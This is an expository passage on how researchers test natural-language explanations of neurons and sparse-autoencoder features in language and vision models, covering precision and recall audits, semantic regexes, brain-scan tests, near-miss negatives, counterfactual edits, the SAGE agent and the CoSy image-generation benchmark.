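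In the precision test, the sample is GPT-3.5's list of 20 words or phrases. For the explanation "words expressing appreciation, importance, or overlooking", the list includes "grateful", "vital" and "ignore", and repeats "crucial" once. GPT-3.5 marks each word or phrase with asterisks in its test sentence, so the researchers know where to read the neuron's activation. If the word or phrase has several tokens, they take the highest activation.

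GPT-3.5 can make mistakes when it writes these examples and when it judges, for recall, which activating strings belong to the set. The researchers checked its work by hand and found more than 95 percent of the sentences valid. Most errors involved spelling, because GPT-3.5 receives tokens and has no direct access to their letters. For explanations about spelling, the researchers used a short program to determine whether a string belonged to the set.

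The 300 GPT-2 XL neurons in the audit all had explanations with simulation scores of at least 0.8. The researchers combined precision (0.64 on average) and recall (0.50) in the F1 score, which is high only if both are high:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

The average F1 was 0.56, compared with zero for explanations paired with randomly chosen neurons. The explanations therefore contain information about their neurons, but they are far less accurate than you would expect from a simulation score of 0.8. Explanations about the form of a word had a precision of 0.78, against 0.62 for the rest.

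Among these neurons, F1 had a correlation of −0.1 with the simulation score, so a higher simulation score did not mean a more accurate explanation. But all 300 scores lay between 0.8 and 1, and a correlation over such a narrow range is often weak even when the two measures agree over a wider one. The result shows that the simulation score can't rank the best explanations, but an explanation with a score of 0.9 may still be better than one with a score of 0.1.

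Part of the error might come from counting every activation above zero. The researchers tested this by training a linear classifier to decide, from a neuron's activation, whether the input fits the explanation. With one neuron, F1 rose only from 0.56 to 0.60, so a poor threshold explains little of the error. With 16 neurons whose explanations were similar, F1 rose to 0.73, but a classifier trained on 16 random neurons reached 0.69. Most of the improvement therefore came from using more neurons rather than from their explanations.

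### Two kinds of error

Many errors for the "days of the week" neuron involve the word "on". The neuron often failed to activate on days that did not follow "on", and it consistently activated on names such as "Google" and "Facebook" when they followed it. The explanation mentions days but omits the grammatical pattern that phrases like "on Monday" share with "on Facebook".

A second neuron had the explanation "small or minor changes, issues or improvements". Huang and colleagues wrote pairs of sentences that differ mainly in one adjective. One sentence said the pandemic had a "negligible" impact on the economy, and its partner said the impact was "drastic". The neuron's activations were about as high on the "big" adjectives as on the "small" ones. It seems to respond to the size of a change, whether large or small.

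Sentences written from this explanation would not have revealed the error, because a generator asked for sentences about small changes would not write "drastic". The researchers read 100 explanations with recall errors, and at least six had this problem with opposites. In most of the others, the neuron activated on a coherent concept unrelated to the explanation. These neurons probably respond to several concepts, and the explanation names only one.

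### What "related to" and "specifically" mean

Huang and colleagues had to decide what each explanation covers before they could count errors, and the wording often leaves this unclear. For example, OpenAI's explanation "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" might cover only periods, or it might also cover question marks, with periods as the main example.

The choice can greatly change the score, even for the same neuron and explanation. Suppose the neuron activates only on periods. If the generator treats "specifically" as a limit, all 20 test sentences end in a period and precision is 1. If it treats periods as the main example, it might write 10 sentences with periods, 5 with question marks and 5 with exclamation marks, which gives a precision of 0.5.

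"Related to" is even less definite, and it appears in more than 30 percent of OpenAI's explanations. "Mentions of pizza and related food items" could include mozzarella, which is an ingredient, or lasagne, which is also Italian. Under a generous reading, almost any food that activates the neuron counts as a match, which raises recall. Precision then depends on how far the generated sentences stray from pizza. If the generator writes 20 sentences only about pizza, they don't test the "related" part.

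Readers usually can't ask an explainer model to clarify an ambiguous phrase, because it has finished running by the time they read the explanation. Huang and colleagues dealt with this by removing ambiguous sentences from their tests, which makes the error counts more reliable but doesn't penalize vague explanations. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) instead uses a filtering prompt that instructs a judging model to be conservative about explanations such as "things", "terms" and "important words", and about broad comma-separated lists.

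### Explanations in a structured language

Huang and colleagues suggest replacing ordinary language with a formal one, such as a programming language, in which every expression has a definite meaning. The simplest candidate is the regular expression, a pattern that a computer can match against text letter by letter. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes an informal trial in which language models turned descriptions of some SAE features into regular expressions. About half the features had an F1 of at least 0.995. The other descriptions were too broad, to varying degrees.

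Writing an explanation in a formal language makes it exact, but doesn't reveal whether it is too broad. In an example from the same work, a feature activates on "Tom" only after "Hello", and the dataset contains "Tom" only in that position. Both the description "Tom" and a regular expression for "Tom" would get a perfect score on this dataset.

A regular expression also can't describe a concept such as "colour" except by listing every colour word. Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Regexes*, therefore designed a language that combines exact strings with broader categories. They developed it by looking through thousands of features and adding an element whenever a pattern kept recurring. It has three basic elements:

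| Element | What it matches | Example |
|---|---|---|
| `[:symbol color:]` | the exact string | "color" |
| `[:lexeme color:]` | forms of the word | "colors", "coloring" |
| `[:field color:]` | members of the category | "red", "blue" |

An explanation can put elements in sequence, list alternatives or require a context. For example, `[:field time:][:symbol p.m.:]` describes a time followed by "p.m.", and an explanation that requires a colour in a political context matches "Green Party" but not "green apple".

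An explainer using this language would have to settle the question about periods. It could write the exact string "." or name a category of punctuation marks, but the language has no equivalent of "specifically". The language also makes explanations more repeatable. When GPT-4o-mini explained the same feature from different samples of activating text, it produced identical semantic regexes 33.6 percent of the time. The figure was 12.2 percent for OpenAI-style explanations and zero for EleutherAI-style explanations, which were much longer.

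Boggust and colleagues conclude that semantic regexes are about as accurate as ordinary language, but their results support this for only one kind of test. In that test, GPT-4o-mini wrote examples from the explanations, and semantic regexes did about as well as the better of the two ordinary-language methods. On one set of features from Google's Gemma 2 model, they scored 0.57 against 0.59, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 means that the generated examples always activate the feature more than random text. On the same features, they did worse in detection (0.79 against 0.86) and fuzzing (0.77 against 0.86). Some of this gap may arise because the model that judges the matches had only a short description of the new language and sometimes misread it.

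Twenty-four AI experts also wrote test phrases. Each expert read six explanations, three in ordinary language and three in semantic regexes. For each explanation, they wrote three phrases that should activate the feature and one near miss that should not. The score was the highest activation among the three phrases minus the activation on the near miss. A large difference means that the reader learned from the explanation what activates the feature and what only comes close.

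Readers of semantic regexes did as well as or better than readers of ordinary explanations on 9 of the 12 features. For the feature that activates on a time followed by "p.m.", every reader of the semantic regex included "p.m." in the matching phrases. One reader of the ordinary explanation took it to mean any time in the evening and left "p.m." out. The study included only features for which both explanations were accurate, so it doesn't show which format helps readers more when the explanation is wrong.

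Shorter explanations sometimes led to worse test sentences. One feature activates strongly on days of the week only when they occur in a full sentence. Given `[:field days of the week:]`, many participants wrote a single word such as "Monday", which barely activated the feature. The longer explanation mentioned "specific events" and led them to write longer phrases, which activated it more strongly.

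Categories also remain open to interpretation, even though the structured language removes the vagueness of "related to". One feature activates on the names of famous musicians, and its semantic regex is `[:field musician:]`. A reader could reasonably expect the feature to activate on "guitarist" too.

Even a clear rule can fail on new data. According to *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026), 79 percent of randomly chosen SAE neurons received a rule, but only 26 percent passed a test on held-out data. The rules usually described only the core of what a neuron responds to.

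### Testing explanations on people

SASC can explain any function from text to a number, including one that predicts activity in a person's brain. Singh and colleagues used brain scanner recordings of three people listening to about 20 hours of podcast stories. The scanner measures activity in voxels, small cubes of brain tissue about 2.6 millimetres wide. For each voxel, the researchers trained a model to predict its activity from a language model's internal activations on the same stories.

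SASC then explained these voxel models with phrases such as "food preparation" and "laughter or amusement". Nobody could measure a person's response to 140,000 separate phrases in a scanner, but a voxel model can process them easily. A good score shows only that the explanation fits the voxel model, which may be wrong about the brain.

In *Generative causal testing to bridge data-driven models and scientific theories*, Antonello, Singh and colleagues (2024) brought the same three people back to test the explanations directly. They chose 17 voxels per person, and GPT-4 wrote stories in which each paragraph focused on the explanation of one voxel. The participants read the stories in the scanner. The researchers compared each voxel's activity during its own paragraph with its average activity during the others.

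Activity was higher for 41 of the 51 voxels, and the average increase was 0.198 standard deviations. That is small, but brain scans are noisy, and the researchers estimate that even ideal stories would typically have produced an increase of only 0.4 to 0.7. For the participant who read the most stories, the increase was 0.79 for the "measurements" voxel and 0.60 for "food preparation". Activity fell slightly for "emotion", "surprise" and "hair & clothing".

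For this participant, the voxel models had predicted that the generated stories would increase brain responses by an average of 1.49 standard deviations, but the actual increase was 0.26. Tests on a language model's own neurons don't have this particular gap, because researchers can measure the neurons directly.

When the researchers looked for the cause of the failures, they found that a voxel was more likely to respond as predicted if two models of it, built on different language models, ranked phrases similarly. The paragraphs matched their explanations well, and how well they matched had almost no connection with whether the voxel responded. The researchers had already selected voxels with high agreement between the two models for the experiment, so an explanation of a typical voxel would probably succeed less often than 41 times in 51.

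GPT-4's instructions for writing the stories included both the explanations and some of the phrases that had most strongly activated the voxel model, and these phrases may have caused part of the response. The researchers also measured other voxels that had the same explanations. Activity there rose by 0.14 standard deviations, compared with 0.19 for the target voxels. The explanations therefore seem to apply beyond the voxels for which GPT-4 wrote the stories, though somewhat less well.

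A brain region can respond to a story written from its explanation even if the explanation is too narrow. One voxel had the explanation "birthdays", and its activity rose during the paragraph about birthdays. But Antonello and colleagues doubt that any part of the brain is specific to birthdays and think the voxel more likely responds to social gatherings in general, which would include birthdays. The experiment therefore doesn't support the claim in Microsoft Research's *Understanding the brain with AI-driven explanations and experiments* that the region "lights up only if the explanation is right".

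Voxels also responded to paragraphs written for other voxels with similar explanations, such as "directions" and "locations". The problem was clearest in three brain regions that respond to places, where the story written for each region activated all three. The researchers then looked for explanations that would activate one region but not the other two, and GPT-4 wrote new stories from them. "Location names" worked for one region and, surprisingly, "unappetizing foods" worked for another. The third explanation, "spatial positioning & directions", still activated all three regions.

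Location names and directions usually occur together in ordinary stories, so a response to such a story doesn't show which one caused it. The new stories could separate their effects because GPT-4 was instructed to include one and leave out the other.

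## Choosing inputs the neuron should ignore

Tests on a model's own units, like the stories for the brain regions, need carefully chosen negatives, which are inputs that should not activate the unit. A generated test is too easy if its negatives are about unrelated topics, because almost any explanation is enough to distinguish them from sentences that activate the unit.

Take an imaginary unit that activates on "belt" in the phrase "under one's belt", as in "She has three titles under her belt", and nowhere else. An explainer describes it as "the word 'belt'", which is too broad. A researcher gives a scoring model this explanation and ten texts, five that activate the unit and five that don't, and the model sorts them. Its result depends on where the five inactive texts come from:

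| Inactive texts | Example | Right with "the word 'belt'" | Right with "the phrase 'under one's belt'" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated sentences | "The soup needs more salt." | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Random corpus text | "The council met in March." | nearly always 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Near misses | "He bought a leather belt." | 5 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

A near miss resembles an activating input but lacks one feature required for the unit to activate. "He bought a leather belt" contains the word "belt" but not the idiom, so the scoring model wrongly predicts that the unit will activate. Random text rarely contains near misses, just as it rarely contained "2001" in the test of the neuron for "2000".

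*Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language* (2025) describes an attempt to replace a model's feature activations with ones predicted from the features' explanations. The rewritten model did badly, mainly because the explanations were not specific enough, so features were predicted to be active on text where they were actually inactive.

### Where near misses come from

A model given only the explanation can't deliberately write the near misses in the table. If the explanation is "the word 'belt'" and the model is asked for near misses that should not activate the unit, it will leave the word out and write something like "He bought a leather strap". The unit doesn't activate on that sentence, so the wrong explanation passes. The unit doesn't activate on "He bought a leather belt" either, but the model can write that sentence only as a positive example, and it exposes the error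 only if the score penalizes each positive example that fails to activate the unit.

Near misses written from the explanation are more useful when the explanation is too narrow. If the explanation is "sporting victories under one's belt", a near miss might be "He has ten years of teaching under his belt". The unit activates on this sentence, although the explanation implies that it shouldn't. Huang and colleagues exposed an error in the same way when they wrote sentences about "drastic" changes for the explanation "small or minor changes".

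Researchers can expose an overly broad explanation by looking for near misses in existing text. EleutherAI tried finding them with SAE features whose directions are similar to that of the feature being tested. Such features often respond to related contexts, so a neighbour of the "under one's belt" feature might activate on leather belts. Passages that activate only the neighbour are good near misses. EleutherAI put its results in an appendix because its method did not fully account for passages that activate both features.

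Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, used a similarity search to find close negative sentences. They report that these sentences refute explanations more effectively and expose biases in existing methods, whose explanations tend to be too broad.

### A test with unrelated negatives

A widely reused test uses the easiest kind of negative, sentences unrelated to the explanation. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 1.5 Pro read each explanation and write five sentences that should activate the feature and five neutral ones that should not. They instructed it to write activating sentences that contain the explanation's own words, represent its concept and interpret it literally, and neutral sentences that are "completely unrelated"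 to it. SASC also used unrelated sentences as negatives.

The researchers run all ten sentences through the subject model and record the highest activation on any token of each sentence. They then average the five values in each group, and the explanation passes if

$$\bar m_{\text{activating}} > \bar m_{\text{neutral}}$$

Any difference is enough, however small. A method's score is the percentage of features whose explanations pass.

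Suppose one of the five sentences written from "the word 'belt'" uses the idiom and activates the unit at 8, while the other four are about clothing. The averages are 1.6 and 0, so the explanation passes. The correct explanation also passes, with averages of 8 and 0, so the test doesn't distinguish the two. If each sentence has a one-in-five chance of using the idiom, the probability that at least one does, and that the wrong explanation therefore passes, is $1 - 0.8^5$, or about 67 percent.

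An explanation that is too narrow does even better. All five sentences written from "sporting victories under one's belt" contain the idiom, and the unrelated sentences don't, so the explanation passes every time. The test never includes a non-sporting use of the idiom, such as "ten years of teaching under his belt", which could show that the explanation is too narrow.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues used the test to compare ways of writing explanations. The usual way gives the explainer a feature's strongest inputs. Their alternative, VocabProj, gives it the output tokens that the feature's direction promotes or suppresses most. They also combined the two, with these pass rates:

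| Units | Strongest inputs | VocabProj | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons, Llama-3.1 8B Instruct | 85.6% | 71.2% | 86.7% |
| SAE features, Llama-3.1 8B (MLP layers) | 56.4% | 20.2% | 62.1% |
| SAE features, GPT-2 small (between layers) | 44.4% | 23.7% | 59.6% |
| SAE features, GPT-2 small (MLP layers) | 39.7% | 6.3% | 51.2% |

Explanations based on the strongest inputs did better than VocabProj on this test, but usually worse on a test of the feature's effect on the model's output. Combining the two sources helped most for SAE features. Transluce's descriptions scored highest for the Llama neurons, at 89.8 percent. A simulator had selected these descriptions from many candidates.

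The pass rates for neurons and SAE features aren't comparable. A neuron has a non-zero activation on nearly every token, so the two averages will almost always differ, and an irrelevant explanation would pass about half the time. This makes the 71.2 percent pass rate for neurons much less impressive than it looks. An SAE feature is usually inactive, so an irrelevant explanation would typically give two averages of zero, which counts as a failure.

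Combining explanations may help partly because it makes them longer. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that a longer explanation gives the generator a better chance of including at least one activating token. Since one can be enough to pass, a long list of guesses is more likely to pass than a short, precise statement. They acknowledge that the pass-or-fail rule may oversimplify how features behave.

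### The same test in SAEExplainer

He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used the test in *SAEExplainer* to evaluate a model they had trained to write explanations. Their prompt is almost identical, including the requests for the explanation's own words and for negatives unrelated to it. GPT-5.4 mini wrote the sentences. For 300 features in layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, 77.3 percent of SAEExplainer's explanations passed, compared with 62.7 percent of Neuronpedia's default explanations and 77.0 percent of those GPT-5 wrote for Neuronpedia.

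They also report the average activations behind these results. In the same layer, SAEExplainer's activating sentences averaged 28.72 and its unrelated ones 0.47. For all five methods compared and all six combinations of model and layer, the average for the unrelated sentences was at most 3.4 percent of the average for the activating ones.

He and colleagues subtract one average from the other and treat a large gap as evidence of "sharp semantic boundaries". But the subtraction changes the ranking of the five methods in only one of the six combinations, where two methods were almost tied. The gap therefore measures how strongly the positives activate the feature, and gives no information about the boundary because the unrelated sentences are far from it.

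The test can catch an explanation that is far too broad. One feature responds to "Hates" in film titles, but GPT-5 explained it as third-person singular verbs ending in "-s". The sentence "The analyst checks the figures twice" fits that explanation, but the feature's activation on it was zero. A generator choosing among thousands of verbs will seldom choose "hates", so this explanation would usually fail the test. The explanation "The word 'belt'" is harder to catch because the generator can easily use the idiom that the feature responds to by accident.

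A test can also miss errors when its generated sentences repeat the explanation's own words. Suppose a unit responds only to the word "crisis" and its explanation is "financial crises". The sentences generated to activate it will probably all contain "crisis", so the explanation passes. Finding the error requires sentences that contain only the concept or only the word. The unit would not activate on a sentence about banks running out of money, but it would activate on one about a midlife crisis.

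He and colleagues did use near misses in a smaller test with people. Three annotators each judged 50 features. For each feature, they read an explanation and two similar texts, one that strongly activated the feature and one that did not activate it at all, and chose the text they thought would activate it. An annotator who guessed would get 25 right on average.

| Explanations | Average correct, out of 50 |
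|---|---|
| Neuronpedia, default | 31.00 |
| GPT | 37.33 |
| Claude | 40.67 |
| SAEExplainer | 43.67 |

The default explanations were only moderately better than guessing. SAEExplainer's lead here is better evidence for its explanations than its score on the generated sentences, because the annotators had to distinguish similar texts. But with 50 features, its three-answer lead over Claude could easily be due to chance.

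### Changing one thing at a time

Two independently written sentences differ in many ways besides the concept in the explanation. For example, a unit that responds to formal prose might have the explanation "court rulings". A generator will probably write formal sentences about courts and more casual ones about unrelated subjects. The unit will then activate more on the sentences about courts, and the explanation will pass the test even though the unit is responding only to their formality.

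Counterfactual editing removes this problem. The researcher holds a sentence fixed, swaps the concept named in the explanation for another, and compares the unit's activations on the two versions:

$$\Delta = f(\text{original}) - f(\text{edited})$$

Changing "the court issued its ruling pursuant to statute" to "the agency issued its forecast pursuant to statute" keeps the tone, length and grammar the same. A neuron that detects court rulings should respond much less to the second version, while one that detects formal prose should respond about equally to both. A researcher using independently written sentences can't tell which of these the neuron detects unless the sentences happen to match in tone.

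One edit is seldom enough. For the imaginary "belt" unit, the results might be:

| Sentence | Expected from "the word 'belt'" | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| She has three titles under her belt. | active | 8 |
| She has three titles under her name. | inactive | 0 |
| He has three titles under his belt. | active | 8 |
| She has three titles on her belt. | active | 0 |

Replacing "belt" with "name" removes both the word and the idiom, so it can't show whether the unit responds to the idiom or only to the word, even though the result seems to confirm the wrong explanation. Replacing "under" with "on" breaks the idiom but keeps the word, which distinguishes the two possibilities. The position of an edit also matters because, in models such as GPT-2 and Llama, a unit's activation on a token depends only on that token and earlier ones. Changing the text after "belt" therefore can't affect the activation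 on "belt".

*Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks* (2021) describes an early use of word swaps on a sentiment classifier. The researchers replaced a word associated with high activation of a feature with one associated with low activation, and the model's label flipped 73.1 percent of the time. They measured the label, not the feature's activation. The swap may well have changed the sentence's own sentiment, so the flips alone don't show that the feature was responsible.

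*Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tests claims about "reasoning features" by editing text. Other researchers had identified such features by comparing activations on step-by-step solutions with those on ordinary text. These texts differ in vocabulary and style as well as reasoning, so the comparison has the same weakness as a test with unrelated negatives.

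The team selected the 100 features with the largest difference in each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. For each feature, they found the tokens that activated it most, such as "wait", and inserted a few of them into ordinary web text. They measured the effect as the average increase in activation divided by the standard deviation. Depending on the combination, 45 to 90 percent of the features showed an increase of at least 0.2 standard deviations.

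That threshold is lenient, especially since the researchers tried several ways of inserting the tokens and kept the largest effect for each feature. But in the 14 combinations that used their main models, between 23 and 66 of the 100 features showed a much larger increase, of at least 0.8 standard deviations. The inserted tokens must have caused these increases, because the rest of each passage was the same.

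Insertion shows that certain tokens are enough to raise a feature's activation. It doesn't show that the feature ignores reasoning when those tokens are absent. Ma and colleagues therefore took 248 of the features that insertion had hardly affected and had Gemini 3 Pro look for counterexamples of two kinds:

- **Style without reasoning.** Gemini wrote ordinary text in the style that seemed to activate the feature, such as a complaint about a noisy coffee machine that begins with "Okay". This counted as a counterexample if the activation exceeded half of the feature's maximum on the original reasoning texts.
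- **Reasoning without the style.** Gemini paraphrased the reasoning texts that activated the feature most, keeping their meaning but changing their wording. This counted if the activation stayed below a twentieth of that maximum.

Gemini had up to ten rounds to find three counterexamples of each kind. It found both kinds for every feature, and none of the 248 qualified as a genuine reasoning feature. In 2024, EleutherAI considered asking models to write text that almost contains a concept, but thought models weren't good at it. Newer models evidently can do this, at least when they are given the unit's activations and can try again.

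These results are strong evidence against the claim that any of the 248 features activates on all and only reasoning. They are weaker evidence that the features have nothing to do with reasoning, and Ma and colleagues leave open the possibility that some respond to a mixture of style and reasoning. Ten rounds give any explanation many chances to fail, so to interpret the count of zero, we would want to know how often a good explanation of an ordinary feature passes the same test.

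### Repairing explanations with counterexamples

A counterexample can also help improve an explanation. In 2023, Bills and colleagues had GPT-4 read an explanation and propose possible counterexamples. They measured the neuron's activations on these, and GPT-4 used the results to revise the explanation. For the "don't stop" neuron, a sentence such as "the bus will stop here" would give GPT-4 a reason to add the missing context. OpenAI's announcement reports that revision increased the scores but doesn't give a figure.

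Han, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SAGE*, turned revision into a longer series of experiments. SAGE is an agent, a system in which a language model chooses its own next steps, and GPT-5 performs all of its roles. For each SAE feature, it works as follows:

1. GPT-5 reads the ten texts that activate the feature most and states four hypotheses, including at least one about what should not activate it.
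2. It writes a test text for each hypothesis, and the system measures the feature's activation on that text.
3. It accepts the hypothesis, rejects it, revises it after a partial match, or keeps it and tries another text.
4. When the tests end, it reviews the evidence, requests more tests if necessary, and combines the accepted hypotheses into a final explanation.

The examples in the review prompt show that negative controls should be near misses. "She left for Paris" and "I bought it for $5" both contain the word "for" but use it differently from "Batteries last for hours". Keeping several hypotheses lets the final explanation cover a feature that responds to more than one thing.

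One feature had the explanation "English negative contractions using 'n't'". SAGE tested "won't" and "don't", neither of which activated the feature, and narrowed the explanation to the ending of "can't". Another feature responds to locks in computer code, which stop two processes from changing the same data at once. Its original explanation mentioned "lock-related constructs", which left unclear whether ordinary uses of "lock" counted. SAGE tested "He turned the lock on the door", and the feature did not respond. The final explanation states that ordinary uses of the word don't activate it.

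Han and colleagues compared SAGE with Neuronpedia's method on 120 features, ten from each of four layers in three models. Both methods used GPT-5 and the same starting examples. They measured the share of newly generated sentences that activated the feature to at least half of its maximum on the starting examples. Averaged over the 12 layers, this share was 0.59 for SAGE and 0.30 for Neuronpedia's method. SAGE also had a higher simulation score on held-out text, 0.71 compared with 0.64.

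The first gain is large partly because SAGE revises an explanation until texts written from it activate the feature, and the measure then checks whether new texts written from it do the same. Neither the revision process nor the measure penalizes an explanation for leaving out other inputs that activate the feature, unless one of the hypotheses happens to cover them. The simulation score is a more independent check because it uses text that SAGE did not write. It improved in 11 of the 12 layers and stayed the same in the other, so the explanations probably improved, but by much less than the first measure suggests.

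Starting with more hypotheses raised the simulation score only slightly, from 0.648 with five to 0.664 with ten and 0.667 with fifteen. *NeuronScope* also revises explanations using activations, but it first separates a neuron's activations into groups, so that each explanation has to cover only one of the things the neuron responds to. For image models, Atkinson and Feucht describe MAIA, an agent that runs a similar loop of experiments and can edit an image to change a single detail.

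## Generating images from the explanation

Researchers can test explanations of units in a vision model with generated images, just as they test explanations in a language model with generated sentences. They turn the explanation into a prompt for a text-to-image model and measure the unit's activation on the result. This lets them test free-text explanations for which nobody has collected labelled photographs.

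Generated images can also separate things that usually appear together in photographs. Bouanani, Berend and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Semantic Projection*, give the example of a neuron that responds to cartons but could be labeled "cat" because cats often sit in cartons. A generator asked for a cat will rarely add a carton, so the neuron's activation should stay low and reveal the error. The error is harder to detect if a spiderweb neuron is labeled "spider", because a generator asked for a spider may well draw a web too.

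### How CoSy scores an explanation

Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024), in *CoSy*, introduced a version of this test that several later studies have adapted. The name is short for "concept synthesis", and the test has three steps:

1. The researchers put the explanation into a prompt, such as "realistic photo of a close up of polka dots". The text-to-image model Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) draws 50 images from it.
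2. They run the vision model on these images and on a control set of natural photographs, usually the validation photographs from the model's own dataset. If a neuron gives a grid of activations, one for each region of the image, they average the grid into one number.
3. They compare the neuron's activations on the two sets.

CoSy uses two formulas for the comparison. Let $A_1$ be the $m$ activations on generated images and $A_0$ the $n$ activations on control photographs. The first formula is the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve:

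$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{nm}\sum_{a \in A_0}\sum_{b \in A_1} \mathbf{1}[a < b]$$

The term $\mathbf{1}[a<b]$ is 1 if the generated image activates the neuron more than the photograph does, and 0 otherwise. The AUC is therefore the chance that a randomly chosen generated image activates the neuron more than a randomly chosen photograph does. An AUC of 0.5 means the neuron's activations don't distinguish the two sets.

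The second formula is the mean activation difference (MAD):

$$\text{MAD} = \frac{\text{mean}(A_1) - \text{mean}(A_0)}{s_0}$$

where $s_0$ is the standard deviation of the activations on the control photographs. It has the same form as the SASC score for text.

Suppose three generated images activate a neuron at 6, 5 and 2, and four photographs activate it at 0, 1, 1 and 3. The generated image has the higher activation in 11 of the 12 pairs, all except 2 against 3, so the AUC is 11/12, or 0.92. The averages are 4.33 and 1.25, and $s_0$ is 1.26, which gives a MAD of 2.45. If the highest activation were 60 instead of 6, the AUC would stay the same, but the MAD would rise to 16.8. Both formulas have biases, and *LINE* notes that neither passes all the sanity checks of Oikarinen and colleagues.

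*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) applies the same scoring to language models, using ten texts that Gemini 1.5 Pro writes from each description.

### A check with known answers

An image classifier has one output neuron for each class, so the correct explanation of that neuron is the name of the class. Kopf and colleagues used this to check their scores. They took 50 output neurons from each of four classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and compared the scores of the true class names with those of randomly chosen ones.

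| Model | AUC, true name | AUC, random name | MAD, true name | MAD, random name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.98 | 0.47 | 6.46 | −0.11 |
| DenseNet161 | 0.99 | 0.44 | 7.11 | −0.19 |
| GoogLeNet | 0.99 | 0.48 | 7.74 | −0.06 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 13.12 | 0.09 |

The control set includes photographs of the neuron's own class, but leaving them out hardly changed the results. The neurons also responded about as strongly to generated images as to photographs of the same class.

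The check shows that CoSy can recognise a correct explanation when the concept is easy to draw and the neuron responds to little else. But the check is lenient. A random class name is nearly always far from the right one, so the check doesn't show whether CoSy could tell "coffee mug" from "cup". Every ImageNet class is also something people photograph, so the check doesn't test the generator on abstract phrases.

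Outside the output layer, quite different explanations of one neuron can all score well. For a neuron near the end of a ResNet50 that classifies scenes, *LINE* reports CoSy AUCs of 0.99 for the label "rapeseed", 0.94 for "green" and 0.81 for "butterfly". All three score well because the control images are random photographs. Most of these have nothing to do with what the neuron detects, so they are easy negatives, as unrelated sentences are.

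### The benchmark

Kopf and colleagues then used CoSy to compare three methods of explaining neurons inside the network, where the correct answers are unknown:

- **MILAN** writes free text, using a captioning model trained on people's descriptions of image regions.
- **CLIP-Dissect** chooses from 20,000 common English words and the dataset's class names. It uses CLIP, a model that measures how well a text matches an image.
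- **INVERT** chooses the dataset label with the highest AUC on labelled photographs.

They scored the explanations of 50 random neurons in the second-to-last layer of each of six models. The table gives the average AUC.

| Model (training data) | MILAN | CLIP-Dissect | INVERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 (ImageNet) | 0.61 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| ResNet50 (ImageNet) | 0.44 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| ViT-B/16 (ImageNet) | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
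| DINO ViT-S/8 (ImageNet) | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.73 |
| DenseNet161 (Places365) | 0.56 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| ResNet50 (Places365) | 0.65 | 0.92 | 0.94 |

MILAN averages 0.56 over the six models, not much better than a random label. Whether INVERT or CLIP-Dissect does better depends on the measure. INVERT has the highest AUC on four models, perhaps because it selects its labels by AUC, while CLIP-Dissect has the highest MAD on five. Some of these leads are tiny, and with 50 neurons, a difference between 0.95 and 0.96 could easily be chance.

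In ResNet18, scores for every method generally fell from the output layer towards the input, more clearly on MAD than on AUC. Early neurons mostly respond to simple properties such as colours and textures, but the methods' explanations tended to name objects, so many of them are probably wrong. Kopf and colleagues also suggest that such properties are hard to put into words.

*LINE* has since achieved an average AUC above 0.8 in every layer tested, including the earliest. Starting from the names of objects, it searches for labels whose generated images strongly activate the neuron. It can therefore succeed by naming an object with the right colour or texture, without naming the colour or texture.

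### Explanations that are hard to draw

MILAN's explanations include "white areas", "similar patterns" and "nothing". Kopf and colleagues acknowledge that a text-to-image model has trouble with such phrases, and that this probably contributed a lot to MILAN's low scores. A low score for "white areas" could mean that the neuron doesn't respond to white areas, or that the generated images didn't show any.

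The search process in *LINE* illustrates how much the wording can matter. A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, proposes a label, and SDXL draws five images of it. The neuron's average activation on these images becomes the label's score, which Llama uses in its next proposal. After ten rounds and a final attempt at a summary, the method returns the label with the highest score. For one neuron, that label was "weightlifting":

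| Label | Average activation |
|---|---|
| weightlifting | 1.46 |
| dumbbell | 0.72 |
| barbell | 0.62 |
| heavy bar | 0.18 |
| weighted axis | 0.16 |

Llama proposed "weighted axis" because dumbbells and barbells both have weights attached to a central axis. The neuron responds to images of both objects but barely responds to images generated from that phrase. "Heavy bar" is a fair description of a barbell, yet it scores less than a third as much. Both phrases are broader than the names of the objects, which may explain part of the drop. But with the most abstract labels, the prompt's lighting and camera angle instructions often affected the images more than the label did.

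Kopf and colleagues reply that difficulty generating images of abstract concepts is also a sign of a problem with the explanations, which people should be able to understand. That is a good reply for "nothing" and "similar patterns", which wouldn't help a person predict the neuron's activations, but a poor one for "white areas". A person can understand an explanation well enough to apply it to existing pictures even if it is a bad prompt for a new one. Anyone can point to the white areas in a photograph, but the prompt doesn't specify whether to draw a snowfield, a shirt or a sheet of paper.

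This puts MILAN at a disadvantage in the benchmark. INVERT uses only dataset labels, which name things that appear in photographs, and CLIP-Dissect uses single words and class names. MILAN is the only one of the three that can produce a phrase like "similar patterns".

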